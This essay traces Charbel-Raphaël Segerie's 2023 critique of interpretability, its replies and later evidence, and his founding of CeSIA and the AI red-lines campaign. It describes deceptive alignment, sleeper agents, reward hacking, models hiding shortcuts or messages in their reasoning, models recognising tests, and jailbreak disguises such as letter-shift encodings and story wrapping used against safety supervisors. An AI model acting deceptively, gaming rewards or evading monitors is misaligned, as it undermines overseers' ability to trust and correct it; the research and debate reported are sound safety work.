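# Charbel-Raphaël Segerie: from criticism of interpretability research to the campaign for AI red lines

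## The 2023 case against interpretability as a route to AI safety

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie is a French AI safety researcher and teacher. In August 2023 he published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* on the forum LessWrong. Interpretability is research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal computations. The field was popular with people worried about dangerous AI, and Segerie had taught it to many of them. Two years later he started the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for internationally agreed bans on AI uses and behaviours too dangerous to permit. The campaign is consistent with the 2023 post, which already ranked coordination and governance above interpretability.

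A neural network is a large set of simple units, or neurons, joined by connections whose strengths are numbers. Developers design a training process that adjusts these numbers automatically, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that result, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. When a language model reads a sentence, each neuron produces a number, called its activation. Researchers can record all the activations, change a few and run the model again, which is more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain.

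Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms a network has learned, part by part. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review of the field, describes its most ambitious goal as a complete specification of the network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. A typical finding is the induction head, a small component of language models that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and "Marie" appears again, an induction head makes "Curie" more likely as the next word.

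Safety researchers wanted to use interpretability to detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only because someone is training or watching it. Such a model's answers would look just like those of a trustworthy one, but examining its internals might reveal the difference. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Evan Hubinger (2022) also argued that if developers cannot see how training changes a model's internals, they have to get those internals right on the first try, and he thought humanity gets almost nothing right on the first try.

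Segerie's background is in engineering. His CV lists a degree from the École des Ponts, a master's in machine learning, research on brain imaging and a year as chief technology officer of a start-up. From 2022 to 2024 he ran the AI safety unit of EffiSciences, a French non-profit. He founded ML4Good, a ten-day bootcamp, and taught a university course called the Turing Seminar. Dana, Ségerie and Berthet reported in *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit* that the unit had reached 700 students in a year, and that 16 of the bootcamp's 36 participants had become highly involved in AI safety. The bootcamp taught the basics of interpretability, and the seminar ended with the subject. In the 2023 post, he wrote of interpretability, "I have redirected too many people to it."

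### Nanda's list and the simpler tools

A theory of impact explains how a line of research would reduce the risk from AI. In March 2022, Neel Nanda listed all the theories he had heard for his own field, 20 in total, in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. He worked at the AI company Anthropic at the time, but was an independent researcher by February 2023, when Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP (2023). Some of the theories involve inspecting models, such as auditing a finished model before release. Others involve effects on society, such as helping regulators write better rules or rival developers trust each other more. One is just a rhetorical question about how understanding our black boxes could fail to help. A small discussion group rated the theories, and auditing for deception came second, behind a general speeding-up of alignment research (the work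 of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend).

Segerie went through nearly the whole list of proposed uses for interpretability and repeatedly answered that "it is probably better to do it without it". People who check models for bad behaviour ask them questions and read the replies. Interpretability had not helped anyone find GPT's jailbreaks, the prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The image generator Stable Diffusion censored pictures by simply measuring how close they were to a list of taboo concepts. Behavioural tests already existed for establishing a norm of inspecting models before release, and a survey of experts on good practice at AI labs had produced 50 recommendations without mentioning interpretability. He thought a public statement on AI risk had done more for cooperation between rivals than interpretability probably ever would.

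Some of his case was anecdotal, as he admitted. He had organised two hackathons on spurious correlations (accidental patterns in training data that mislead a model) and strongly nudged the participants towards interpretability tools, but nobody used them.

The examples, which describe the tools of 2023, give a company good reason to test its models without waiting for interpretability. They are much weaker evidence that better interpretability tools would also do worse than behavioural tests, which are least useful for detecting deceptive alignment. To support that stronger conclusion, Segerie needed arguments about what interpretability could ever achieve.

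Segerie began with prediction, the second theory on Nanda's list. Nanda had suggested that understanding how models change with size would let researchers extrapolate to future systems. He cited induction heads, whose sudden appearance shows that a model may gain abilities quickly during training. Segerie replied that interpretability had not made this discovery. Researchers had regularly measured the model's error during training and tested whether it could copy a random series of tokens, the word fragments that language models read. The model failed at first and succeeded after some training. Interpretability research then showed that the jump coincided with the formation of induction heads. Segerie made the same argument about grokking, in which a network that has only memorised its training examples begins, much later and rather abruptly, to get new examples right. Researchers observed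 grokking before they analysed the network's internals. He asked whether there were any counterexamples to this pattern.

Two cases are a small sample, and a mechanism that researchers find late can still improve their next forecast. The order of discovery therefore matters less than the fact that Segerie knew of no forecast that interpretability had improved.

### Auditing for deception

Segerie thought detecting deception was the main motive for the whole field. Nanda had thought that this might be easier than a full audit, and that looking at random parts of a model might plausibly be enough. Segerie did not see how. He gave the example of a circuit, a group of components that carry out a task together, in GPT-2 small, an early and modest language model. The circuit determines which of two names should come next in a sentence. He estimated that fully explaining it would take a three-hour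 video, which would explain why the model outputs "Mary" rather than "John" but not why those two names are the candidates. He did not see how such an explanation would help an auditor looking for deception.

Segerie used Hubinger's tree, which arranges the problems of interpretability in eight levels, to show how far the field had to go. Hubinger distinguishes best-case transparency, where researchers choose a part of the model and understand it, from worst-case transparency, where they can tell whether something exists anywhere in the model.

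| Level in Hubinger's tree | What researchers could do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Understand most of the important parts of a trained model |
| 2 | Understand why training produced those parts |
| 3 | Train a model against their tools without spoiling the tools, for chosen parts |
| 4 | Check the whole of a non-deceptive model for a given property |
| 5 | Understand why training produced such a property |
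| 6 | Train a non-deceptive model to have or lack such a property |
| 7 | Do what level 5 requires, for deceptive models |
| 8 | Do what level 6 requires, for deceptive models |

Segerie wrote that the field had reached level 2, had already met negative results at level 4, and would need level 7 or 8 to combat deception. "Reached" was his own reading; Hubinger had reported meaningful progress on level 2 and expected people to solve pieces of different levels out of order. But the two men agreed on the main point. An inspector who understands most of a model may miss deception in the rest, or in how harmless-looking parts interact, and a model that knew about the inspections could make a habit of rarely thinking about deception.

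Segerie quoted another passage by Hubinger, about a factory cleaning robot that has no plan for what to do if it finds itself in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may contain no plan for seizing it, but might still take the chance when it came. An inspector would then find no plan because none existed yet. Segerie also cited a related warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that if developers train a model until their detector stops flagging anything, they also select for thoughts that the detector misses.

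Hubinger drew the opposite conclusion from the same tree. He called transparency "the least replaceable necessary condition" for a good outcome, so he saw the amount of work ahead as a reason to start. Segerie thought transparency could be replaced. Much of the dispute is about whether any other method can deal with a deceptive model, and on that question Segerie's case depends on the alternatives he later proposed.

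### Enumerative safety

Enumerative safety means listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations rather than as a single neuron. Segerie considered the strategy doomed, and his two-minute critique of it was among the parts of the post he was most confident in. He also thought that complete reverse engineering often amounts to enumerative safety, and that the programme of Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher at Anthropic, did too, with a list of circuits in place of the list of features.

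His main objection is that a feature is not dangerous in itself. If a researcher visualises channel 127 in layer 53 of a network and sees something like a gun, the network may be dangerous, or it may be good at recognising dangerous guns, as a security camera should be. The researcher cannot tell from the label whether the network is dangerous, just as a chemist cannot tell from a list of atoms whether a molecule is poisonous.

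Segerie also argued that nobody had properly defined the word "feature". Networks seem to pack more features into a layer than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition, so one neuron may help represent several unrelated things. An inspector therefore has to consider combinations of neurons, not just each neuron separately. A hypothetical layer of 4,096 neurons contains about 8.4 million pairs and 11.4 billion triples, and inspecting every triple at one second each would take more than 360 years. The number of all possible sets of neurons has 1,234 digits, and there are even more possible directions, because a direction also specifies how much each neuron contributes.

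This arithmetic rules out only brute-force search. It would not apply to a tool that found the directions a network uses without trying the rest. Anthropic was working on such a tool, called dictionary learning, in 2023. Segerie followed the work but remained unconvinced, because his main objection was that even with a perfect dictionary of features, an inspector who found the gun feature would still not know what to make of it.

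Segerie argued that the properties that make a model dangerous are high-level abilities such as hacking, flattering its users, or situational awareness, which is a model's understanding of what it is and where it is. Situational awareness probably draws on ordinary information such as the date, the location and what the user currently needs, and removing that information would make the model worse at its job. Deception may also arise from harmless parts. *Deep Deceptiveness*, an essay he cited, describes an AI whose individual steps of thought all look innocent. Deceiving people happens to serve the AI's goals, and a general problem-solver tends to find whatever serves its goals.

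Some past research also supported his argument. Researchers had spent years automatically labelling neurons in vision networks, but he saw no change in how anyone made vision systems safer. Small language models were also hard to explain. In one study of a two-layer model, researchers stated which computations they believed mattered, then tested how much of the model's performance those computations accounted for. After four rounds of refinement they had recovered 86%, and they did not expect ever to reach an explanation that people could fully understand.

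The gun example seems to me the strongest thing in the post, if one is careful about what it refutes.

It rules out certifying a model as safe on the basis of feature labels alone. A feature could still be a clue, for instance if it became active while a model answered a question about its own intentions, and an auditor might find that useful alongside other evidence.

"Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability" makes some exceptions. Segerie found it promising to look for a model's goal and redirect it, since this wouldn't require understanding the whole network. He was also "kind of excited" about latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's internal activations to provoke failures that no test prompt would trigger.

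### Possible harms, and the limits of success

Segerie also argued that successful interpretability research could be risky, because learning how a model represents information helps people build stronger models. He thought they would benefit before safety researchers did, since performance is easy to measure and safety has no comparable measure. He noted that knowledge of induction heads had already contributed to better architectures. The evidence was slight. Peter Barnett, whom he quoted on this point, had seen only two such papers on language models, both from the same lab. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that interpretability achieves little. Both can be true only if capability researchers can use partial insights that safety researchers can't, which is possible, but two papers are not enough to establish it.

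His argument that interpretability can create false confidence was stronger. Pixel attribution methods produce heat maps meant to show which parts of an image influenced a classifier, and tests had shown that most of these methods are generally misleading. He gave his own experience as another example, saying he had once spent five hours on the mathematics of induction heads and come away feeling that he understood so much more. He also suspected that some safety research served to make the large labs look respectable while they built more powerful systems.

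Segerie argued that even complete understanding would leave people in danger, just as atomic bombs are dangerous even though engineers know exactly how they work. Many of the disasters on his list involved no deceptive AI, so interpretability would have nothing to detect. He also compared interpretability with coordination, and this comparison matters most for his later career. He wrote, "There is a level of coordination above which we don't die", and said that no such threshold exists for interpretability. He added that a version of the argument applies to alignment research in general.

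### How crowded was the field?

In his 2023 post, Segerie argued that too many beginners were choosing interpretability if it was only one reasonable bet among several. At the end of a round of ARENA, an AI safety training programme, in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were on interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons, excluding the one on governance. The students at the last three ML4Good bootcamps before the post were all initially interested in interpretability.

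This is fairly good evidence that interpretability was fashionable among newcomers, because the signs come from different programmes and agree, but it is a weak measure of the whole field. The sixteen projects make up a single cohort, and the organiser of that round objected that they were meant to teach engineering. The hackathon ratio is given to two decimal places without the number of events, and it counts people who attended a short event rather than careers or funding. The ML4Good students had signed up for a camp with interpretability on its syllabus. Segerie himself was less confident that senior researchers were over-represented. Finally, a headcount cannot show that a field has too many people unless one already knows what their work is worth, which was the point in dispute.

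### What he proposed instead

As a technical alternative, Segerie proposed keeping models' reasoning in readable English. A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token takes one pass through the network. Segerie did not believe a network could plan a takeover within a single pass, so he thought the first AI systems of roughly human ability would have to write out part of their reasoning. People or other models could read this written reasoning, called a chain of thought, which he considered far easier than probing activations.

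The idea came from Fabien Roger's *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, which describes a world where the first systems able to automate all cognitive tasks have language models at their core. Roger gave that world a 20% chance if such systems arrive before 2030. Segerie put it at about 60% but did not repeat the condition, so the two figures may not be directly comparable. Neither man thought readable reasoning was enough. Roger warned that such systems "are not safe by default", and Segerie knew of research showing that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its answer. A model might also hide messages in ordinary-looking prose. Segerie wanted developers to train models to reason step by step, and he wanted regulation that would help make Roger's hypotheses true.

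Most of his other suggestions were meant to support governance. He asked for benchmarks of dangerous capabilities, definitions that policymakers could use, demonstrations that would alarm the public without making any model more dangerous, and an AI equivalent of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. He summed up his agenda as "Slow Capabilities through a safety culture" and proposed waiting a couple of decades before reconsidering whether to build the most powerful systems. He acknowledged that he would not argue much for these projects in the post, so its comparison is lopsided, with thousands of words of objections to interpretability and very few to the alternatives.

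Segerie also warned readers that he had erred on the side of making his claims too strong, hoping to start a discussion. A discussion followed, and he later graded his own claims. Even in 2023, he called interpretability research commendable and wanted some researchers to continue it. His own organisation was moving only partly towards politics. In their plans for the following year, Dana and colleagues promised training days on AI governance and more technical work on policy, but intended to leave promoting concrete measures to other organisations.

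## Replies to the post and how its claims have held up

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* drew more than 90 comments on LessWrong, some from people who did the kind of research it criticised. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, disputed the post's whole way of reasoning. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before it was understood, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. Much of the post has the form "I don't see how interpretability would do this", and Ngo answered that nobody sees how until someone invents the technique. He advised looking for deep problems with striking phenomena and quick experimental feedback, and thought interpretability had all of these.

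Segerie replied that this "proves too much". He saw no way to tell a promising field from an unpromising one without going through its difficulties, and he wanted reasons to think the benefits outweighed the harms. Ngo agreed that junior researchers were probably overweighting interpretability. Segerie admitted that he had not made the positive case for governance and coordination, and said he hoped to do so in another post. Ngo was not optimistic about that case because he thought most coordination research was shallow, in that it helps people act now but doesn't teach them how to do better later.

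Ngo's examples are weaker than they look, since people remember the curiosities that proved useful and forget the others. Another commenter argued along similar lines that physicists may never find a satisfactory theory of why a given material superconducts, and that even with one, designing a material that factories can make cheaply is a separate problem. Still, Ngo had found a real gap, because one person's failure to picture uses in 2023 is weak evidence about tools that don't exist yet. Abram Demski read the post to see whether it would persuade him not to do interpretability. He said that it mostly hadn't, writing, "We can just do better work."

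Segerie had also asked whether interpretability ever discovers a phenomenon first, and commenters under *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* suggested an example. Researchers had trained a network only to continue sequences of moves in the board game Othello, and they found a representation of the board inside it. By altering that representation, they showed that the network used it to predict moves. This is hard to establish from the moves alone, which might reflect only the statistics of past games. The finding is not a forecast about future systems, so it does not refute Segerie's narrower claim about prediction.

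### Shah, Hubinger and Greenblatt

Rohin Shah, who worked on safety at Google DeepMind, described interpretability as a bet on new tools that other safety methods could use. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other. Interpretability might let each debater criticise the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments. It might also help investigators tell whether an AI system that had done something alarming was deceptive or merely mistaken.

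Shah then pointed out that two of Segerie's objections, that interpretability can help capability researchers and that training against a detector is dangerous, apply to any technique for building aligned models. Shah wished Segerie had instead written a post "against almost every theory of impact of alignment".

Segerie largely agreed. He thought most alignment work mattered less than governance, which received much less funding. He had chosen interpretability as "a comparatively narrow target to train my writing". His primary goal was coordination and a safety culture. His secondary goal was a pause in AI development, but only if alignment made no significant progress. He urged DeepMind to use its prestige for papers that help people coordinate, and suggested that interpretability could be done outside the big labs.

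Another reply is evidently Evan Hubinger's, because its author says Segerie quotes him on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability tools. Hubinger still thought it was hard, but he complained that Segerie had left out the other half of his view, that every alternative is harder. He argued that a deceptive model need not write its deception legibly in its chain of thought. If it did, developers would have to train it to stop, which might only teach it to hide the deception better. Hubinger also thought safety evaluations might well become the main tool of AI governance, and that good evaluations would probably require interpretability.

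Segerie's worry about chains of thought was a good one. "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. The model then mentioned a smaller share of its shortcuts. Segerie's bet on readable reasoning therefore depends partly on developers' restraint in training.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, shared Segerie's pessimism, but only about mechanistic interpretability. He thought it would have to meet a very ambitious standard to be useful. Researchers would need to be able to explain almost any randomly chosen part of a model, and the explanation would have to be good enough to build a model as capable as one trained with 90% of the original computing power. For a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), he estimated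 the whole explanation would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages.

Existing work fell far short of this. Researchers explained carefully chosen parts of models, and models that relied on these explanations typically performed worse than far smaller ones. Greenblatt saw a clearer use for top-down methods, which look for a high-level property of a model without first explaining the components beneath it. The post had not emphasized this distinction, which turned out to matter a good deal.

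### Vaintrob on blanket criticism

Dmitry Vaintrob returned to the subject in early 2025 with *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*. He thought Segerie's post was largely good and well argued, but he identified three general reasons for pessimism in it and tried to show that each fails in at least one plausible future.

One argument is that cryptography implies a network could in principle contain deception that no inspector could find. Vaintrob accepted this, but replied that training produces only certain kinds of network. Similarly, no general method can prove things about every computer program, yet engineers do verify particular programs, including versions of the Linux kernel.

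He also accepted that nobody is likely to explain a large model neuron by neuron. But an engineer can judge whether a bridge will stand without tracking the crystals in its steel, because small-scale events affect the large scale only through a few well-understood quantities, such as heat and strain. If networks work the same way, deception would be a large-scale behaviour, and an inspector might need to check only a couple of such behaviours for each token.

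Vaintrob sympathized most with the complaint that interpretability is progressing too slowly. He thought it very likely that extremely strange, powerful AI would arrive before even messy tools for tracking deception. He hoped the field resembled physics in the early twentieth century, when experimenters had many new ways to probe the atom but did not yet know which findings were fundamental.

Vaintrob acknowledged that he had set himself an easy task. A single plausible story refutes the claim that interpretability can't work, and he did not consider any of his stories more than 50% likely. Segerie had not made that claim, since he wanted some people to stay in the field. Vaintrob's essay is a good answer to anyone who cites the 2023 post as proof that the field is hopeless, but he did not argue in it that interpretability was more important than coordination. The two men may not disagree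 very much about how many researchers the field should have.

### Segerie's grades for his own claims

Each year, LessWrong users review posts from about two years earlier to see which have held up. For the review of 2023 posts, in December 2024 or January 2025, Segerie went through *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* claim by claim and published his assessment as a comment under the post. He used five grades for the probability that he had been right: above 90%, 70–90%, 30–70%, 10–30% and below 10%.

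| Claim in the 2023 post | Probability of being right | Segerie's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability does not predict future systems well | Above 90% | He knew of no reliable prediction |
| Reverse engineering has no clear way forward | Above 90% | Current techniques still dealt with toy models |
| Enough coordination would save us, and interpretability has no such threshold | Above 90% | He still stood by it |
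| Labelling features does not show which are dangerous | 70–90% | It was unclear how to use the labels |
| Models will probably reason in readable English | 70–90% | This seemed to be happening |
| Whatever interpretability can do, other methods probably do better | 30–70% | Basically right so far, but perhaps not in future |
| Auditing for deception is out of reach | 30–70% | "Out of reach" was a little too strong |
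| Listing all of a model's features is not feasible | 30–70% | He had been too confident |
| Interpretability could do harm by making AI more capable | 10–30% | He was probably wrong |
| Useful results would be too dangerous to publish | Below 10% | They probably wouldn't boost capabilities much |

In the autumn of 2023, Segerie debated Lucius Bushnaq of the safety organisation Apollo Research in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss interpretability*. When the moderator asked for his strongest argument, he led with his claim about auditing for deception. In the self-review he proposed a more modest version, that auditing for deception without interpretability was "currently much simpler". The first major audits had come from prompting models and observing their behaviour. The revised claim is about which tools were ahead in 2024, and is much weaker than a claim that interpretability could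 never be used to audit for deception.

Segerie's grades call for some caution because he was judging his own claims. He decided what counted as a claim and how strictly to read it. He gave some of the top grades to statements that events could hardly have refuted, such as his wish for a more diverse field. He also gave high marks to most of the alternatives he had recommended, and thought they had advanced safety more than interpretability had, but he didn't measure the effect of either. By then he was running an organisation devoted to some of those alternatives. He did admit to being wrong, though, and the claims he marked down include some of the most alarming in the post.

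In 2025, an interpretability researcher who counted the post among their three main early influences wrote that they disagreed with many of its specific claims and were no longer sure they would recommend it. They still wished there were more sceptical writing like it, because much of the core research is not peer reviewed.

### What sparse autoencoders changed

Most of Segerie's new optimism came from sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, the tool behind the dictionary learning that had left him unconvinced in 2023. Researchers record a model's activations on a large amount of text, then train a second, simpler network to rebuild those activations by adding entries from a long dictionary of directions, with a penalty for using many entries at once. Only a few entries are active on any passage, so people can often work out what an entry, or feature, represents by reading the passages that activate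 it. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the early example of a feature for "God" in a simple network of 512 neurons.

Friends of Segerie's had tried the idea, apparently without success, and he was surprised when Anthropic made it work on Claude Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model. He now conceded that enumerative safety "could represent an endgame for interpretability", but he did not think SAEs were close to it.

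His first worry was about what SAEs leave out. An SAE that reconstructs 65% of the variance in a model's activations leaves the other 35% as error. A model run on the reconstruction would perform like a much smaller one, so whatever separates the large model from the small one is missing from the SAE's dictionary. He also suspected that some features are spread over several layers or exist only during a computation, and that some are beyond human understanding.

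The other problem concerned hidden triggers. A sleeper agent is a model that researchers train to behave well until a particular cue appears in the prompt. If they train an SAE on text without the cue, the bad behaviour never occurs, so the SAE has nothing to learn it from and its dictionary may contain no sign of deception. Segerie, who credited Fabien Roger with raising such points, conceded that the example might be a little unfair, because a sleeper agent's own training data does contain deception. It is still a serious objection to any safety certificate based on a list of features because, much as with Hubinger's cleaning robot, the list can include only what has already happened.

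SAEs had not answered the objection about the gun feature either. Segerie still saw a difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying". The excitement had also produced some of the false confidence he had warned about. He quoted the researcher Stephen Casper, who knew of a policy memo that apparently called AI safety advocates silly on the grounds that mechanistic interpretability had been solved.

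Segerie was more impressed by methods that find one useful direction in a model's activations and then monitor or change it. Anthropic had detected sleeper agents with probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, and he was "very surprised" by how well the probes worked on new cases. He wanted to know whether they would also work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. He was also interested in a report by the company Sieve that SAEs had beaten other ways of steering a model on a commercial task, where prompts often exceeded 10,000 tokens and models ignored their instructions. That report seems to conflict with his statement that he couldn't name one mechanistic technique that outperformed classical methods on a realistic task, but he said Sieve's example might still be a toy.

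### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on SAEs. The team had built classifiers to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. Some were linear probes applied directly to the activations, and others used an SAE's features. The linear probes worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of request that were not in the training data, while the SAE classifiers did distinctly worse on those. The team decided to make SAEs a lower priority.

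This is good evidence for Segerie's doubts about SAEs, but it does little to support his slogan that things are better done without interpretability, because the winning method also used the model's internals. As Greenblatt would have predicted, the top-down tool was more useful even though it explains very little.

Neel Nanda, whose list of theories Segerie had attacked, was running the DeepMind team by then. In interviews recorded in July 2025, he called SAEs overrated and said he had moved away from his hope of fully reverse-engineering models. In "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability", he and his colleagues later proposed judging research by measurable progress on tasks that matter for safety, which is close to the standard Segerie had applied in 2023. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that interpretability takes more resources than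 competing methods, so researchers will keep whatever improves the score and neglect understanding. Ngo's defence of basic science would support the same objection.

Segerie's claim about auditing has held up less well. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, using techniques that included SAEs. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and it failed. Searching the training data also helped, so the experiment does not show how much of the success was due to interpretability. It also tested only an objective that the researchers had planted.

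OpenAI researchers reported a more suggestive case the same year, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They compared GPT-4o with a version that had learned to cheat on its tasks. Both scored 0% for misalignment on the main behavioural test, but an SAE showed that a feature linked to a "toxic persona" was more active in the version that cheated. The SAE thus revealed a difference that the behavioural test had missed, which is the kind of case Segerie had been unable to find in 2023. The more active feature is only a warning sign, since it does not establish what the model would go on to do.

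Anthropic has also used interpretability to assess models before release. In September 2025, its researchers found internal representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to the model recognising that it was being tested. When they suppressed these representations, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. Questioning a model from outside has no direct equivalent of this experiment, which addresses a problem central to deceptive alignment.

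Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the general case for interpretability research. He argues that nobody has solid real-world evidence of models seeking power through deception because nobody can catch them thinking about it, so the debate relies on theoretical arguments that some people find compelling and others laughable. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist, adds in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study undaunted. Potts's argument is a reason to attempt the research, but it is little help in predicting whether researchers will succeed before they need the results.

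Perhaps the most telling verdict on auditing is Nanda's own. His May 2025 essay, "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI", recommended interpretability as one imperfect layer of defence among several. A comment under it is evidently Segerie's, as it repeats a sentence of the self-review almost word for word. He thanked Nanda, hoped Anthropic would change its plans accordingly, and took the essay as a case for "reducing the focus a bit" on interpretability and diversifying. He thought interpretability might be most useful as a complement to AI control, meaning measures to keep a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned. He also remained unconvinced that a scheming, deceptive AI was the main danger, and named two others that inspecting a model's internals would not prevent, the gradual loss of human influence and the concentration of power.

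## Founding CeSIA and launching the Global Call for AI Red Lines

In 2023, Segerie's colleagues at EffiSciences planned to leave the promotion of concrete policy measures to other organisations. In the spring of 2024, he and several of them set up the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), the French Center for AI Safety, in Paris. CeSIA began as part of EffiSciences, but in an early appeal for funds it said that public advocacy, not previously a priority, would now be one of its core activities.

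Segerie became executive director. Florent Berthet, who had been running EffiSciences, took charge of operations. Alexandre Variengien, the head of research, had co-written the study of the GPT-2 small circuit that Segerie used as an example in his 2023 post. The founders budgeted $338,000 for twelve months.

When CeSIA introduced itself on LessWrong, shortly before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, it had eight employees and did four kinds of work. Teaching was the oldest. The ML4Good bootcamps had run more than ten times, in several countries, and were about to become a separate organisation. CeSIA kept the accredited university courses and was turning them into a textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*. For its policy work, it held round tables with the OECD, the AI company Mistral and French regulators. It also advised French YouTubers, and one of their videos on AI risk passed three million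 views in a month. The fourth activity was technical research.

Neel Nanda asked in a comment on the funding appeal whether CeSIA was taking on too much for such a small and new organisation. Berthet conceded that it might have to do fewer things, but he thought the activities supported each other, since the courses brought in volunteers and the research helped it gain access to public institutions.

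The founders' reasoning was close to that of the 2023 post. They described AI safety as "at its root" a coordination problem, and expected policymakers' and the public's lack of understanding to hold up any technical solution. In the self-review, Segerie presented CeSIA as an attempt to achieve more of his old agenda of slowing AI capabilities through a safety culture. He wrote that he was "very confident" that this reduced risk much more than his previous work had, and "proud to have pivoted".

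### Testing the safeguards

CeSIA, a policy organisation, said it did technical research because the work could supply "new narratives" to present when discussing AI risks. Its main project tested supervisors, the separate programs that companies place around a language model to catch harmful requests. CeSIA used an early version of the project, in 2024, to support the narrative that such safeguards have many weaknesses.

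Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested that claim more fully in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*. They assembled 990 benign, borderline and harmful prompts across 11 categories of harm, then produced more than 5,000 disguised versions. Some disguises were simple encodings, such as replacing each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet. Others wrapped the request in a story, or came from a second AI model that kept rewriting the prompt until it worked. The researchers used these prompts to compare five specialised supervisors with general-purpose language models, which they simply asked whether each prompt was harmful.

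| System | Kind | Plain requests about weapons of mass destruction caught | Plain requests about malware and hacking caught | False alarms | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 100% | 96.7% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 100% | 100% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Mistral Large | General | 100% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | Specialised | 100% | 93.3% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
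| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 63.3% | 90.0% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 0% | 6.7% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

LLM Guard had the oddest results, catching about 80% of the disguised prompts and almost none of the plain ones. (The paper's summary table reverses these figures, but its text and breakdown by category show that the column headings are swapped.) LLM Guard had apparently learned to recognize jailbreaks but not harmful requests.

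The title refers to an older "bitter lesson" in AI research, that general methods with more computing power tend to beat hand-crafted ones. The evidence here is good for the highest and lowest scores but weak for those in between. NeMo scored within the margin of error of Mistral Large, and NeMo was also a general model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate prompt. Mariaccia and colleagues tested only single text prompts and had no access to the supervisors that companies like Anthropic build for their own models.

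They also found that general models often answered questions they had themselves classified as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to 30% of cases and Mistral Large in more than half. This suggests that having a model check each request before answering it would be a simple improvement.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) soon weakened this lesson. It compared 33 newer systems and found that the best specialised supervisors matched the best general models at spotting harmful content, with detection rates of 93–96%. Specialised supervisors also typically ran about five times faster, though general models still tended to do better against jailbreaks. The first study is therefore better evidence that buyers in 2025 needed independent tests than that specialised tools have no future. Neither study looked inside a model, which fits Segerie's old preference for testing behaviour.

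### From the Code of Practice to a global campaign

CeSIA also took part in drafting the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out measures developers can take to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to his CV, Segerie contributed to all three rounds, and the final draft included some of the recommendations word for word, though he does not identify the passages. Charles Martinet, now CeSIA's head of policy, had been an independent expert in the same process. Nearly 1,000 participants were involved, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*.

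The Code illustrates the problem that the red-lines campaign was meant to solve. It requires companies to define the level of serious risk they will accept, but companies may choose different levels, and several already had. As CeSIA's *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines* describes, the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic both had thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but OpenAI's was a fivefold acceleration and Anthropic's a twofold one. Some developers had no thresholds at all. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading companies had promised to set out the risks they would consider intolerable, but nothing stopped a company from setting its limits too high or ignoring the promise, which would put more cautious companies at a disadvantage.

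Segerie's organisation had been working towards an international response for some time. In 2024 it published a newspaper article, supported by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, on the urgent need for red lines. It also co-organised a symposium in Paris where all the panellists were interested in the idea. In early 2025 some of the team thought a global appeal would take ten days, but it took until September.

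### What the Call asks for

Three organisations ran the Global Call for AI Red Lines: CeSIA; The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The text, about 200 words long, warns of engineered pandemics, mass manipulation, unemployment and the loss of meaningful human control. It urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

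Journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Call, a civil-society petition, on 22 September 2025, in a speech at the meeting that opened the General Assembly's high-level week and marked the UN's 80th anniversary. The UN did not adopt the Call, and member states did not vote on it. Bengio mentioned it at the Security Council later that week, and Segerie discussed it on a panel at UN headquarters.

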